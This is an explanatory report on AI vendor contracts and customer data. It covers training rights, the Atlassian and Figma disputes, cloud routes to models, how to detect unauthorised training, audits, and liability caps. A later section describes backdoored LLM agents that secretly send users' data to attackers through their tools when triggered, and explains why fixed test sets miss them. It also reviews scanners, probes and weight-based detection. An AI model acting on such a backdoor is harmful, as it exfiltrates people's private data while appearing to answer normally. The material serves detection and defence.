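Terms.Law's *Figma and Salesforce Sued Over AI Training Data* (2025) explains why ordinary contracts handle training on customers' content badly. They tend to distinguish customer data, which the vendor uses to provide the service, from service data such as logs and usage figures, which it uses to improve the service. Training fits neither category well. If a chatbot vendor treats its transcripts as "logs", a member's account of losing her job could be classed as service data, which is less protected.

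The law firm Venable warns vendors that they may accidentally breach a narrow contract by using customer data with an AI tool, and suggests that they consider broadening their terms. A vendor may want broader terms only to send a question to a model, but a credit union that renews its contract without rereading it could agree to much more than that.

It is hard to tell how common these rights are. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published figures in March 2025 through CodeX, a centre at Stanford Law School. They come from TermScout, a company that rates the fairness of technology contracts:

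| What the contract contains | AI vendors | Wider software market |
|---|---|---|
| Rights to use data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |
| A warranty that the product will match its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| A commitment to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

From these figures, AI vendors seem to ask for more data and promise less in return. But Mack describes the AI contracts only as "a sampling", without saying how many there were or how they were chosen, and had limited, anonymised access to TermScout's data. The 92% also isn't the share of vendors that train on customer data, because compiling usage statistics could count as using data beyond what the service needs. Mack reports that many of the contracts allow retraining, but gives no percentage. TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* says that AI clauses don't yet have settled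 benchmarks, since some vendors rule out training while others reserve broad rights for "service improvement".

### Disputes at Atlassian and Figma

Atlassian makes Jira and Confluence, which organisations use to track work and write internal documents. Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI* announced that from 17 August 2026 the company would change how it uses customers' data to improve its AI features. UC Today's *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier* (2026) reported that Atlassian would collect metadata and some of the content inside its products by default.

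The Stack's *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users* reported that only the highest-paying customers could opt out. Seibert Group, a firm that works with Atlassian's products, reports in more detail that customers on every plan can opt out of sharing content, such as Confluence page text and Jira comments. It says only Enterprise customers can opt out of sharing metadata, meaning de-identified, pooled measures such as readability scores and common search patterns.

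The difference matters to a credit union that handles complaints in Jira. If an employee pastes a member's letter into a ticket, the letter is content, and an administrator who knows about the setting can keep it out of training. Atlassian made the setting available on 16 April, four months before the change, so this was unlike the quiet revisions that the US Federal Trade Commission warned companies about in 2024. Still, a customer who had checked Atlassian's terms in 2025 needed to check them again. The Stack also reported that Atlassian promised to retrain models after a customer opts out, which goes further than most opt-outs.

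Bloomberg Law's *Figma Trained AI on User Data Without Consent, Class Action Says* (2025) describes a lawsuit against Figma, which makes design software. Raza Khan, a startup founder, alleges that Figma broke its earlier promises by training AI models on users' designs without asking them. Figma denies this, and said in a statement quoted in LexisNexis' *Figma sued for allegedly misusing customer data for AI training* that it trains on customer data only with explicit authorisation.

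In May 2026 a federal judge sent Khan's claims against Figma to arbitration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Startup Founder Must Arbitrate AI Training Claims Against Figma* (2026). Khan had accepted terms of service that let the arbitrator decide whether the dispute belonged in arbitration. The judge therefore didn't decide whether Figma trained on the designs or whether its terms allowed it.

### What de-identified data still contains

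Vendors often want wider rights over data once they have removed names from it, as Atlassian does with its metadata. This gives the organisation's members some protection, but the data still contains what the organisation knows about its own work.

Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, imagines a manufacturer that gives an AI company twenty years of equipment-failure records. The company deletes employees' names, customer identifiers and serial numbers, then uses the rest to improve its system. The system can still learn that a particular combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history predicts a failure three weeks later. A rival manufacturer that uses the system may benefit from this discovery without seeing any of the records. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak".

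Clauses on ownership and deletion don't prevent this, so Brown thinks a contract should also address what a system may learn.

A credit union's loan files contain similar knowledge, such as the early signs that a borrower needs a hardship plan. If a vendor trains a shared model on those files, a larger lender using the same model could benefit, which would hurt the credit union more than its members. Training on fraud checks would be more serious, because a model that learned which transfers the credit union lets through unchecked could help someone steal from members.

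Brown's example is hypothetical, and one organisation's records may make little difference to a very large model. Those records would matter more to a vendor that serves 50 credit unions. A small credit union sees few frauds, so it might gain more from a pooled fraud model than it gives up by sharing its records. It could reasonably agree to share them if it understands the terms.

Google's purchase of data from Spirit Airlines shows how much de-identified records can be worth. Spirit shut down in May 2026. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reported that Google agreed to pay $10 million for business data that included about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams chats. Even if everything else in the sale was worth nothing, that is less than two cents a message:

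$10,000,000 / 600,000,000 ≈ $0.017

The sale excluded Spirit's 97.5 million passenger profiles but included about 30 million lines of code, along with marketing and project records, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). Google said a third party would remove personal information before Google received anything.

The flight attendants' union objected to the sale, arguing in a filing quoted by Fortune (2026) that the privacy protections were designed for consumers while most of the data was about employees. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*, reports that 121 federal lawmakers also criticised the sale. Google then agreed to exclude health records, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary records and identity documents. It also accepted a review of the de-identified data by an independent assessor chosen with the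 union, and promised not to try to re-identify anyone. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, and the judge approved the sale on 17 November.

These protections are stronger than those in a typical software contract. Ars Technica's *Flight attendants freaked out that Google is buying tons of Spirit employee* (2026) reports that the same terms would supposedly bind third parties if Google sold access to the data. Some risk remains because there are so many messages. If the cleaning left a recognisable person in one message in 10,000 (an invented rate), 60,000 such messages would remain. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that whenever someone copies, licenses or steals a dataset like this, somebody finds a way to connect the details.

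The cleaning also isn't meant to remove what Google wants. Experts told Smalley that the messages will be useful for training agents to do professional tasks, and they can serve that purpose without names. A credit union's own chatbot vendor could also go bankrupt, and that vendor's emails and support chats could describe how the credit union works and might discuss its members.

### Reaching a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft

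A cloud platform can keep a customer's content away from the model provider entirely. AWS's *Data protection* explains that on Bedrock, Amazon copies the provider's software into accounts that Amazon runs. The provider can't enter those accounts, so it can't see the prompts, replies or logs. This protects a customer better than a promise not to train, because the provider can't train on messages it never receives. The customer still has to trust Amazon to maintain the separation.

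That separation was in doubt in June 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to accept a setting that sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and might have people review them. Security analysts at Securosis argued that Amazon had broken the guarantee that led regulated companies to choose Bedrock.

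AWS's *Data retention* now describes that setting as "legacy" and states that Bedrock doesn't currently share content with model providers. For the Fable models, Amazon itself keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them. However, Anthropic's Service Specific Terms exempt Covered Models from the rule that Anthropic has no access to content on Bedrock. A customer that wants to rule out such access for Fable should ask for a written commitment.

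Google Cloud sells Claude in two versions. In the Google-managed version, Google is the data processor, the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf. Authorised Google Cloud employees may assess flagged prompts to Fable and Mythos. In the Anthropic-managed version, the customer signs in and pays through Google, but Anthropic is the data processor.

Microsoft's arrangements for handling customer data depend on both the model and the product. Microsoft itself hosts OpenAI's models in its Foundry service, and says OpenAI can't access customers' prompts or replies. For Claude in Foundry, Microsoft names Anthropic as the data processor. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that this was true even of the option called "Hosted on Azure", and that content flagged for safety review could leave Microsoft's cloud. It quoted someone whose client, a large Dutch bank, refused to use Claude through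 Foundry because of how the service handled data. But Microsoft says that in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Anthropic works as a subcontractor under Microsoft's own terms. A health plan that has approved Claude in Copilot would therefore need to review Claude in Foundry separately.

| Route to the model | Who handles the content | Whose data terms apply |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from OpenAI or Anthropic | The provider | The provider's |
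| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon's, with Anthropic's exception for Covered Models |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google's, with the same exception |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft's |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
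| Claude in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft, with Anthropic as subcontractor | Microsoft's |

A vendor that says it uses "Claude on AWS" could mean Bedrock, where Amazon handles the content, or Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic does. None of these routes restricts the software vendor, which can read each message before it reaches the cloud.

### Terms to pass down the chain

Business Law Today (2024) recommends that buyers of AI systems include clauses on data ownership and security. A credit union also needs terms that control training by every company that receives its data. Terms.Law suggests stating separately whether the vendor may use content to provide the service, to improve it, and to train general models. The following terms build on that advice:

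| What the vendor should agree to | The gap it closes |
|---|---|
| It will use member data only to provide the service, and won't train models for itself or other customers on it | A right to "improve" products could include training |
| The ban covers de-identified, pooled and derived data | A model can learn how the credit union works from data without names |
| It will keep data-sharing settings off at the provider and the cloud platform | The vendor controls these settings, and the credit union may not see them |
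| It will obtain the same promises from every company it sends the data to | The provider's promise covers only whoever signed with it |
| It will name the provider, the exact cloud service and the retention setting, and give notice before changing them | The same model can come with different data terms |
| Any new use for training needs the credit union's signature | A vendor could otherwise change a default through its online terms |
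| It will delete the data when the contract ends, and any buyer of the business must accept the same limits | A bankrupt vendor's records may be up for sale |

A vendor can back some of these promises with technical controls. On Bedrock, for example, it can block everyone in its organisation from turning on data retention, and show the credit union the rule that does so. A company as large as Atlassian is unlikely to negotiate with one credit union, but the credit union can switch off content sharing itself and keep members' details out of its tickets.

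## Whether a customer can detect a breach or a poisoned model

A credit union with a no-training term might want to check whether the provider is keeping its promise and whether somebody has poisoned the model behind its chatbot. It can look for a breach by searching for traces of text it already has, but to find poisoning it has to look for a behaviour it can't describe in advance.

### Testing whether a model trained on a text

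Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. It works because training on a text usually makes that text slightly easier for the model to predict. The basic version goes like this:

1. Run the text through the model and record the probability it gives to each token.
2. Average the logarithms of those probabilities.
3. Do the same with a reference model, which should be as similar as possible but must never have trained on the text.
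4. Subtract the reference model's average from the suspect model's, and conclude that the suspect trained on the text if the difference is above a chosen threshold.

If the text has N tokens, the score is:

score = (1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ(suspect model) − (1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ(reference model)

Suppose the average is −2.10 for the suspect model and −2.15 for the reference model. The score is 0.05, so the suspect model assigned a typical token about 5% higher probability than the reference model did. Without the reference, the test would mostly measure how ordinary the text is, since any model can easily predict "How can I help you today?"

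The tester sets the threshold by scoring texts that neither model trained on. If 1% of those texts score above it, the test has a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### Why many tests did no better than guessing

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) reports results from a range of these tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In most settings, the tests barely beat random guessing. One reason is that the models had trained on a huge dataset and gone over it very few times, so a single text left little trace. Another is that text a model has trained on often closely resembles text it hasn't. For example, a new message to a credit union may share most of its wording with thousands of older ones.

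Some tests had looked much better than this because of a flaw in how researchers evaluated them. The WikiMIA benchmark treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as text the model was trained on and articles from 2023 onward as text it wasn't. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple classifier that identified 94.7% of the older articles, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, using only the articles' words and no access to any language model.

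*CheckMIABench* avoids the problem by using a model from partway through its training. The developers had shuffled the training data, so the texts just before and just after that point are of the same kind, but the model has been trained only on the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues ran six published attacks on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. None ranked texts used in training above unused ones significantly more often than chance.

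### What stronger attacks achieve

Those six attacks did not use separately trained reference models, which take a lot of compute to train. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each one on a random half of a text collection, so about half the models were trained on any given text. The attack, LiRA, checks whether the suspect model's score for a text is more like the scores of the models trained on that text or the scores of those that weren't.

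On models trained with one pass over a typical amount of data, LiRA ranked a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it at most 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the largest model, the figure was 55%. LiRA did better when data was repeated. Its figure for a small model rose from 62% to 74% when the researchers trained the model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it.

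Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurement of the trace a single exposure to a document leaves in a model, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, also publishes the training data and its order. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair. Then they repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's pretraining with the chosen documents inserted. The institute's own run, which was otherwise the same, served as a nearly perfect reference.

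Training on a new document once made its tokens about 2% more probable on average. This effect was clear across thousands of documents but too small and variable to identify most individual ones. The test ranked trained documents above untrained ones 77% of the time, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it identified only 3.8% of the trained documents. Without a reference model, the best result for this ranking was 57%.

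A test with a 1% false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms when few of the texts it checks were in the training data. Suppose a provider wrongly trained on 240 of a credit union's 120,000 conversations. The test would flag about 9 of the 240, along with about 1,200 conversations that the provider never trained on.

Short forum posts were easier to detect than long scientific papers. Chatbot messages probably resemble forum posts more than papers. The test detected 52% of the posts when its threshold was set from similar posts, but that result relied on the nearly perfect reference, which no customer of a commercial provider could have.

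Testing a collection works much better than testing one document, because small effects add up. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs give an 80% chance of detecting training, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They would need 87 pairs if they used an earlier published version of the same model as the reference, because it is a weaker one.

The pairs have to match closely, though. Scientific papers that the model never saw also became easier to predict because it had trained on similar ones, and this effect was nearly twice as large as that of training on a particular paper. If a provider had trained on another lender's conversations with permission, this credit union's conversations would also be easier for the model to predict. A fair comparison therefore needs text from the same credit union that the provider never received, such as notes of similar conversations in its branches.

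### Planting canaries

A customer that plans ahead can avoid the matching problem by placing a canary, a unique made-up text, in its data and later checking whether a model was trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that an ordinary membership test can't prove a provider trained on a text, because nobody knows how the text would have scored if the provider hadn't trained on it. According to the paper, three kinds of evidence are sound: randomly chosen canaries, watermarks placed in the data, and recovery of a substantial piece of the training data from the model.

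Say a credit union invents a member called Orla Pennifeather and has a computer pick a random six-digit number. It sends its chatbot several messages containing "Orla Pennifeather's locker code is 402917", and keeps a dated record of the number. When the provider releases a new model, the credit union ranks all million possible codes by how probable the model finds them in that sentence. The result is the canary's exposure, the same measure that Tramèr and colleagues used for hidden numbers:

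exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the real canary)

Here are three possible results:

| Rank of the real code | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 − 0 = 19.9 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 30 | 19.9 − 4.9 = 15.0 | 30 in 1,000,000 |
| 400,000 | 19.9 − 18.6 = 1.3 | 40% |

If the model never trained on the canary, the real code is equally likely to have any rank. The chance of a given rank or better is the rank divided by the number of possible codes, which equals 2^(-exposure). The average exposure for a model that never trained on the canary is about 1.4, so the last result in the table is no sign of a breach. The unused codes replace the reference model, because the real code was chosen at random from the same set.

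Several canaries can reveal a weaker trace than one can. If the credit union plants 20 and the provider doesn't train on them, about 10 should rank in the top half, and the chance that 17 or more will is 0.13%. The credit union should choose the 17-canary threshold before it looks at the results, because with 20 canaries there is an 18% chance that at least one will rank in the top 1% by luck.

A canary shows that someone trained on the text, but not how they got it. The credit union could plant different canaries in messages sent through its chatbot vendor and messages sent directly to the provider. If a vendor canary turned up in the provider's model, the vendor might have switched on data sharing. Staff would also need to keep canaries off the web and out of personal accounts. The credit union would need to run the test from an account with no saved conversations or document store, because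 otherwise the chatbot's software might add a canary to the prompt and the model would repeat it.

### What gets in the way

Ranking a million codes requires the model's probabilities, which providers often withhold. According to *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026), GPT-4's API returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, and tests that needed probabilities couldn't run on Claude 3.

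A customer can estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times, but this is slow. Even if training left a strong trace, raising the real code's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, the customer would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing the code once.

*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) presents a cheaper way to test whether a model was trained on an ordinary text. The method asks the model for the next word several times at each point in the text and counts how often its answer matches the real word or comes close in meaning. It uses these counts to estimate the score that the model's hidden probabilities would have given. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected an average of 42% of the texts used in training across GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, but only 22%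 for Claude.

These results are surprisingly good for such limited access, but we may learn little from them about private conversations. The researchers used 240 short passages from WikiMIA-25, a newer benchmark in the WikiMIA family. If its trained and untrained passages also differ by date, the method could be picking up the same differences in wording that misled earlier work. Wikipedia text also has many more copies on the web than a member's message does.

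A canary made of a six-digit code next to a name looks like private information, so a provider's filters may replace it before training. Two words picked at random from a list of 1,000 also give a million possibilities, and are more likely to get through. But the provider could still have removed the canary and trained on the rest of the message, so failing to find the canary in the model's output is weak evidence that the provider kept its promise.

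In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the test caught 6% of scientific papers the model had seen once, 41% of those seen four times and 79% of those seen eight times. These figures are rough because each level had only about 100 pairs. A credit union should probably plant each canary at least eight times, but the provider's deduplication may remove identical copies. The credit union can reduce this risk by putting the canary sentence in messages that otherwise differ.

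A customer can test only released models that return text. If a provider broke its promise by training a fraud classifier or an internal research model on the customer's data, the customer could not detect it with a canary.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to reverse engineer the services, extract data except as the services permit, or bypass protective measures. Asking a model to complete a sentence is ordinary use, but sending 30,000 requests to recover a number from the training data might count as extraction. A customer that breaks these rules could also be liable for indirect losses, which the agreement otherwise excludes. A credit union that wants to use canaries should get written permission to test for them. The permission doesn't need to identify the canaries.

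### What audit reports examine

An auditor can inspect records that a customer never sees. Business customers most often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

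OpenAI's agreement lets customers request the company's latest audit reports once a year. The agreement describes the audits as evaluating the design and effectiveness of OpenAI's security policies, procedures and controls. The reports are OpenAI's confidential information, so a credit union can't publish one to reassure its members.

A security audit doesn't necessarily check what goes into a training set. An auditor might confirm that only 12 approved engineers can open the API logs, without looking at what those engineers did with them. A report that also covers confidentiality or privacy is more useful if the company has listed a relevant control, such as software that keeps business accounts' data out of training. The credit union should check that the report covers the product it uses, look for that control, and read how the auditor tested it.

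Auditors also tend to examine samples. If one of the 250 training sets a provider built in a year wrongly included business data, and the auditor looked at 25 of them, the chance of picking the bad one would be 10%. An audit is more likely to catch a provider that has no control at all than to catch a single mistake.

A newer option combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says it adds technical tests of agents, which the assessors repeat every quarter. Tests of an agent's behavior don't show whose data trained the model, so a credit union would still need to ask about training.

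### The auditors that six companies have agreed to hire

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The commitment is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits. It implements an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

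These auditors probably won't check whether providers train on business customers' data. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord calls for companies to control the capabilities and alignment of their models, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems without permission. The outside auditor assesses whether those controls work. Mascellino doesn't mention customer data.

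The auditors may be more useful for detecting poisoning. A backdoor makes a model behave in ways its developer didn't intend, so controls on alignment could reasonably include a search for backdoors. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and those standards may determine what the auditors check.

Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI audits, so it would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about these omissions. Two companies could both meet the commitment with audits of very different quality.

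### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A credit union that tests each new model version with a fixed set of questions will probably miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model answers correctly unless a question contains the trigger.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) shows how little a backdoor can affect ordinary performance. The researchers planted backdoors that make an agent send a user's data to an attacker through the tools it uses. The models scored less than 1% lower on a general benchmark than before. Triggers of two or three words worked more than 96% of the time, while at most about 0.3% of ordinary questions set off the backdoors.

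If each question had a 0.1% chance of setting off the backdoor by accident, a set of 500 questions would have about a 39% chance of setting it off at least once. Staff would also have to notice. An agent can give a good answer about late fees while sending the member's records somewhere else, so testers need to check its tool use as well as its replies.

If an attacker chooses a meaningless string as the trigger, there is almost no chance that anyone will enter it by accident. There are about 209 billion strings of eight letters, so the credit union would need more than six years to try them all at 1,000 a second.

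### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

The best methods for finding unknown backdoors examine the model itself, so only the provider, or someone running an open-weight model, can use them.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner relies on models memorising some of the poisoned text. It has the model generate text without a question, then searches the output for possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models. It was less reliable when the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Because only 13 were clean, a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still pass all of them about 5% of the time.

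The scanner's approach may also fail when a text's meaning, rather than a fixed phrase, triggers the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the approach on a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor.

Other methods compare a model's parameters before and after fine-tuning. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of the changes. It flagged 40 of 47 updates containing a backdoor that replaced web addresses with ones the attacker had chosen, and it described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates. When the researchers told it that the replacement was intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47. A dishonest employee might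 therefore hide a backdoor by writing a plausible description of the update.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistical test that flagged every backdoor the researchers tried. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, because they had been trained at a lower learning rate than the clean models used to set the threshold. A correction removed both false alarms. The test worked by smaller margins on models other than the one it was developed on, and for one of those the researchers had only one clean model to set the threshold.

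A provider could also watch for a backdoor while the model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work on probes, which are simple classifiers that analyze a model's internal activity. In models that researchers had backdoored, probes detected upcoming misbehavior with a ranking accuracy above 99%, even without examples of the trigger. Nobody has shown that they would work as well on a backdoor planted by a real attacker.

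An API customer can only send prompts and read replies. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that needs only that access, which is to repeatedly feed a model its own replies and see whether a backdoor appears. The backdoor appeared in 2.16% of rounds on average, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. The rate varied widely between the six models, with 7% for one and zero for another. On Llama-3.2, the method found the backdoor once in 190 rounds but raised two false alarms in 193 rounds with the clean version, so it couldn't distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one.

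| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trigger in the Haystack* | The model's files | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Language model reading a summary of changes | Parameters before and after fine-tuning | 40 of 47 updates | 7 of 320 clean updates |
| Statistical test of changes | Parameters before and after fine-tuning, plus clean models to compare | All those tried | 0 of 6 clean models after correction, 2 of 6 before |
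| Feeding replies back to the model | Prompts and replies only | 2.16% of rounds; none in one of six models | 0.17% of rounds |

At these error rates, nearly all alarms will be false if backdoors are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 fine-tuned updates has a backdoor and a company scans 1,000 of them with the language-model method. The method has an 85% chance of flagging the backdoored update and will also flag about 22 clean ones. That is still few enough for experts to examine by hand.

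A credit union that fine-tunes an open-weight model can scan it for backdoors itself. A credit union that uses a commercial API can ask the provider which scans it runs before release, which models it has tested them on, and how many known backdoors the scans missed.

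## What a customer can do if the promise is broken

Suppose a credit union pays OpenAI $60,000 a year for the model behind its chatbot, then discovers that OpenAI has trained on its members' conversations. This would be hard to prove, but assume the credit union can. When the news gets out, it spends $20,000 moving the chatbot to another provider and loses $4.98 million in income as members close their accounts, for a total loss of $5 million. Under the contract, it might recover all of that or less than half of one percent, depending on how an arbitrator classifies the breach.

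### The cap on damages

Two clauses in OpenAI's services agreement limit what either side can recover. One rules out indirect damages, including lost profits. The other caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid OpenAI in the twelve months before the event that caused the loss.

A breach of confidentiality lifts the bar on indirect damages but leaves the liability cap in place. Gross negligence or wilful misconduct lifts both. These terms come from the May 2025 version and seem to have changed little since. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same exceptions to the cap from the current agreement. OpenAI's public-sector version keeps the confidentiality exception and adds fraud as an exception to the cap.

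Like Anthropic's, OpenAI's confidentiality clause covers customer content and limits how the provider may use it, so unauthorised training would break it as well as the no-training clause. The credit union should claim under both. If D is its direct loss, I is its indirect loss and F is the year's fees, it can recover:

- for an ordinary breach of contract, the smaller of D and F;
- for a breach of confidentiality, the smaller of D + I and F;
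- for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, D + I.

Anthropic's terms also exclude indirect damages and cap the rest at twelve months' fees. Their only exception is for indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses when an outsider sues. If the lost income counts as indirect, the credit union would recover:

| How the arbitrator classes the breach | Under OpenAI's terms | Under Anthropic's terms |
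|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breach of the no-training clause | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Breach of confidentiality | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Gross negligence or wilful misconduct | $5 million | $20,000, unless the law overrides the limits |

Lawyers often disagree about which losses are direct. If the credit union also had to spend $500,000 to notify members, and the arbitrator treated that cost as a direct loss, the credit union would recover $60,000 in each of the first two rows. That is 1.2% of the original loss, and the most it could recover without proving gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

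The timing of the breach also affects the cap. A customer that had paid OpenAI for only three months when the training happened would have a cap of $15,000. Anthropic's cap is based on fees paid "in the previous 12 months", but the wording doesn't specify when that period ends. A customer that discovered the training two years after leaving might have to argue that the period ended at the breach, because otherwise its cap could be zero.

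A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap for misuse of its data. A cap of ten times the annual fees would still limit this credit union's recovery to $600,000, but it would give the provider more reason to be careful.

### Whether deliberate training is wilful misconduct

OpenAI's agreement doesn't define wilful misconduct. The credit union's case would be strongest if an executive knew about the no-training clause and told staff to use the conversations anyway. OpenAI could reply that breaking a contract on purpose isn't automatically misconduct. Businesses sometimes break a contract because paying damages is cheaper than keeping it, and a cap that disappeared whenever this happened would give little protection. But secretly using members' financial records is worse than delivering goods late to save money, and I think most arbitrators would agree.

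The case is weaker if the provider acted on purpose but believed the contract allowed it. For example, OpenAI might train a fraud classifier on flagged messages because its lawyers think the exception for preventing abuse covers this. Even if the arbitrator disagreed, an honest misreading would probably be an ordinary breach.

An accident, such as an engineer copying a log without removing the business accounts, isn't wilful. It could be gross negligence, which in California means a failure to take even slight care or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. Having no checks at all might qualify, but a single slip that gets past several checks is unlikely to.

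California law, which governs both companies' contracts with American customers, may also override a cap. In April 2025, the state's supreme court ruled in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, though it can limit them for a breach of contract alone. To avoid the cap, the credit union would therefore have to show that the provider also broke a duty that exists apart from the contract, for example by committing fraud or invading privacy. This argument matters most against Anthropic, whose terms have no exception for wilful misconduct.

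### Arbitration, injunctions and leaving

Both providers require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. An OpenAI customer first fills in a form and tries to settle. After 60 days either side can start arbitration, and whoever starts it pays the filing fees. A single arbitrator hears the case in San Francisco, by video or on written submissions. Anthropic's process is similar, with a 45-day wait, and its European and British customers arbitrate in Dublin.

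Legal fees can make a claim worth at most $60,000 too expensive to pursue, since a lawyer charging $500 an hour would use up the whole award in 120 hours. Both contracts rule out class actions, but OpenAI's has a partial substitute. If at least 25 customers with the same or similar lawyers file much the same claim within 90 days, the arbitration company groups the claims into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. Fifty credit unions with $60,000 caps could together claim $3 million, which would justify hiring experts to examine the provider's training records.

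The credit union may care more about stopping the use of its data than about money. Anthropic's arbitration clause lets either side ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. OpenAI's clause allows this only for misuse of its services or infringement of intellectual property, so the credit union would probably have to ask the arbitrator instead. OpenAI's confidentiality clause supports such orders specifically for wrongful "disclosure", and OpenAI could argue that training uses the data but discloses nothing until a model repeats it.

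The credit union can also end its contract. OpenAI's customers can terminate for a material breach that OpenAI fails to fix within 30 days, and the rest of any minimum spending commitment then does not become due at once. It is unclear how OpenAI could fix this breach, since deleting the log would not change a model it had already trained. Anthropic lets customers terminate at any time and promises to destroy confidential information promptly on request, except for backups and anything the law requires it to keep.

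Before doing any of this, the credit union should ask the provider in writing to preserve the relevant logs and training records. Otherwise the provider's normal 30-day deletion could remove the evidence.

### Members and other outsiders

A credit union member whose conversation went into training has no rights under OpenAI's agreement, which rules out claims by anyone except the two parties. Neither does a credit union that uses the model through a software vendor, if only the vendor signed. Anthropic's terms have no equivalent sentence, but a member would still have to persuade a court that the contract was meant to benefit her.

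However, the cap generally doesn't bind someone who never agreed to it, so the credit union's member could still sue the provider under privacy law. In the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement, the customer promises to cover OpenAI's costs from outsiders' claims related to customer content, and the cap doesn't apply to that promise. Read literally, that promise could make the credit union pay for OpenAI's defence against the credit union's own member.

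An arbitrator might well refuse to let OpenAI pass on the cost of its own breach. Anthropic's terms explicitly excuse each side from covering claims to the extent that they arise from the other's breach. OpenAI removed the customer's promise to cover claims from its public-sector terms. A private customer of OpenAI should ask for Anthropic's wording in its order form.

### After the contract ends

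Ending the contract doesn't cancel a claim for something the provider did while it was in force. A claim over training that happens afterwards is harder, because the May 2025 agreement's list of surviving sections includes the limits on liability but not the no-training and confidentiality clauses. OpenAI's 2023 terms were better on this point because they expressly kept confidentiality obligations in force after termination.

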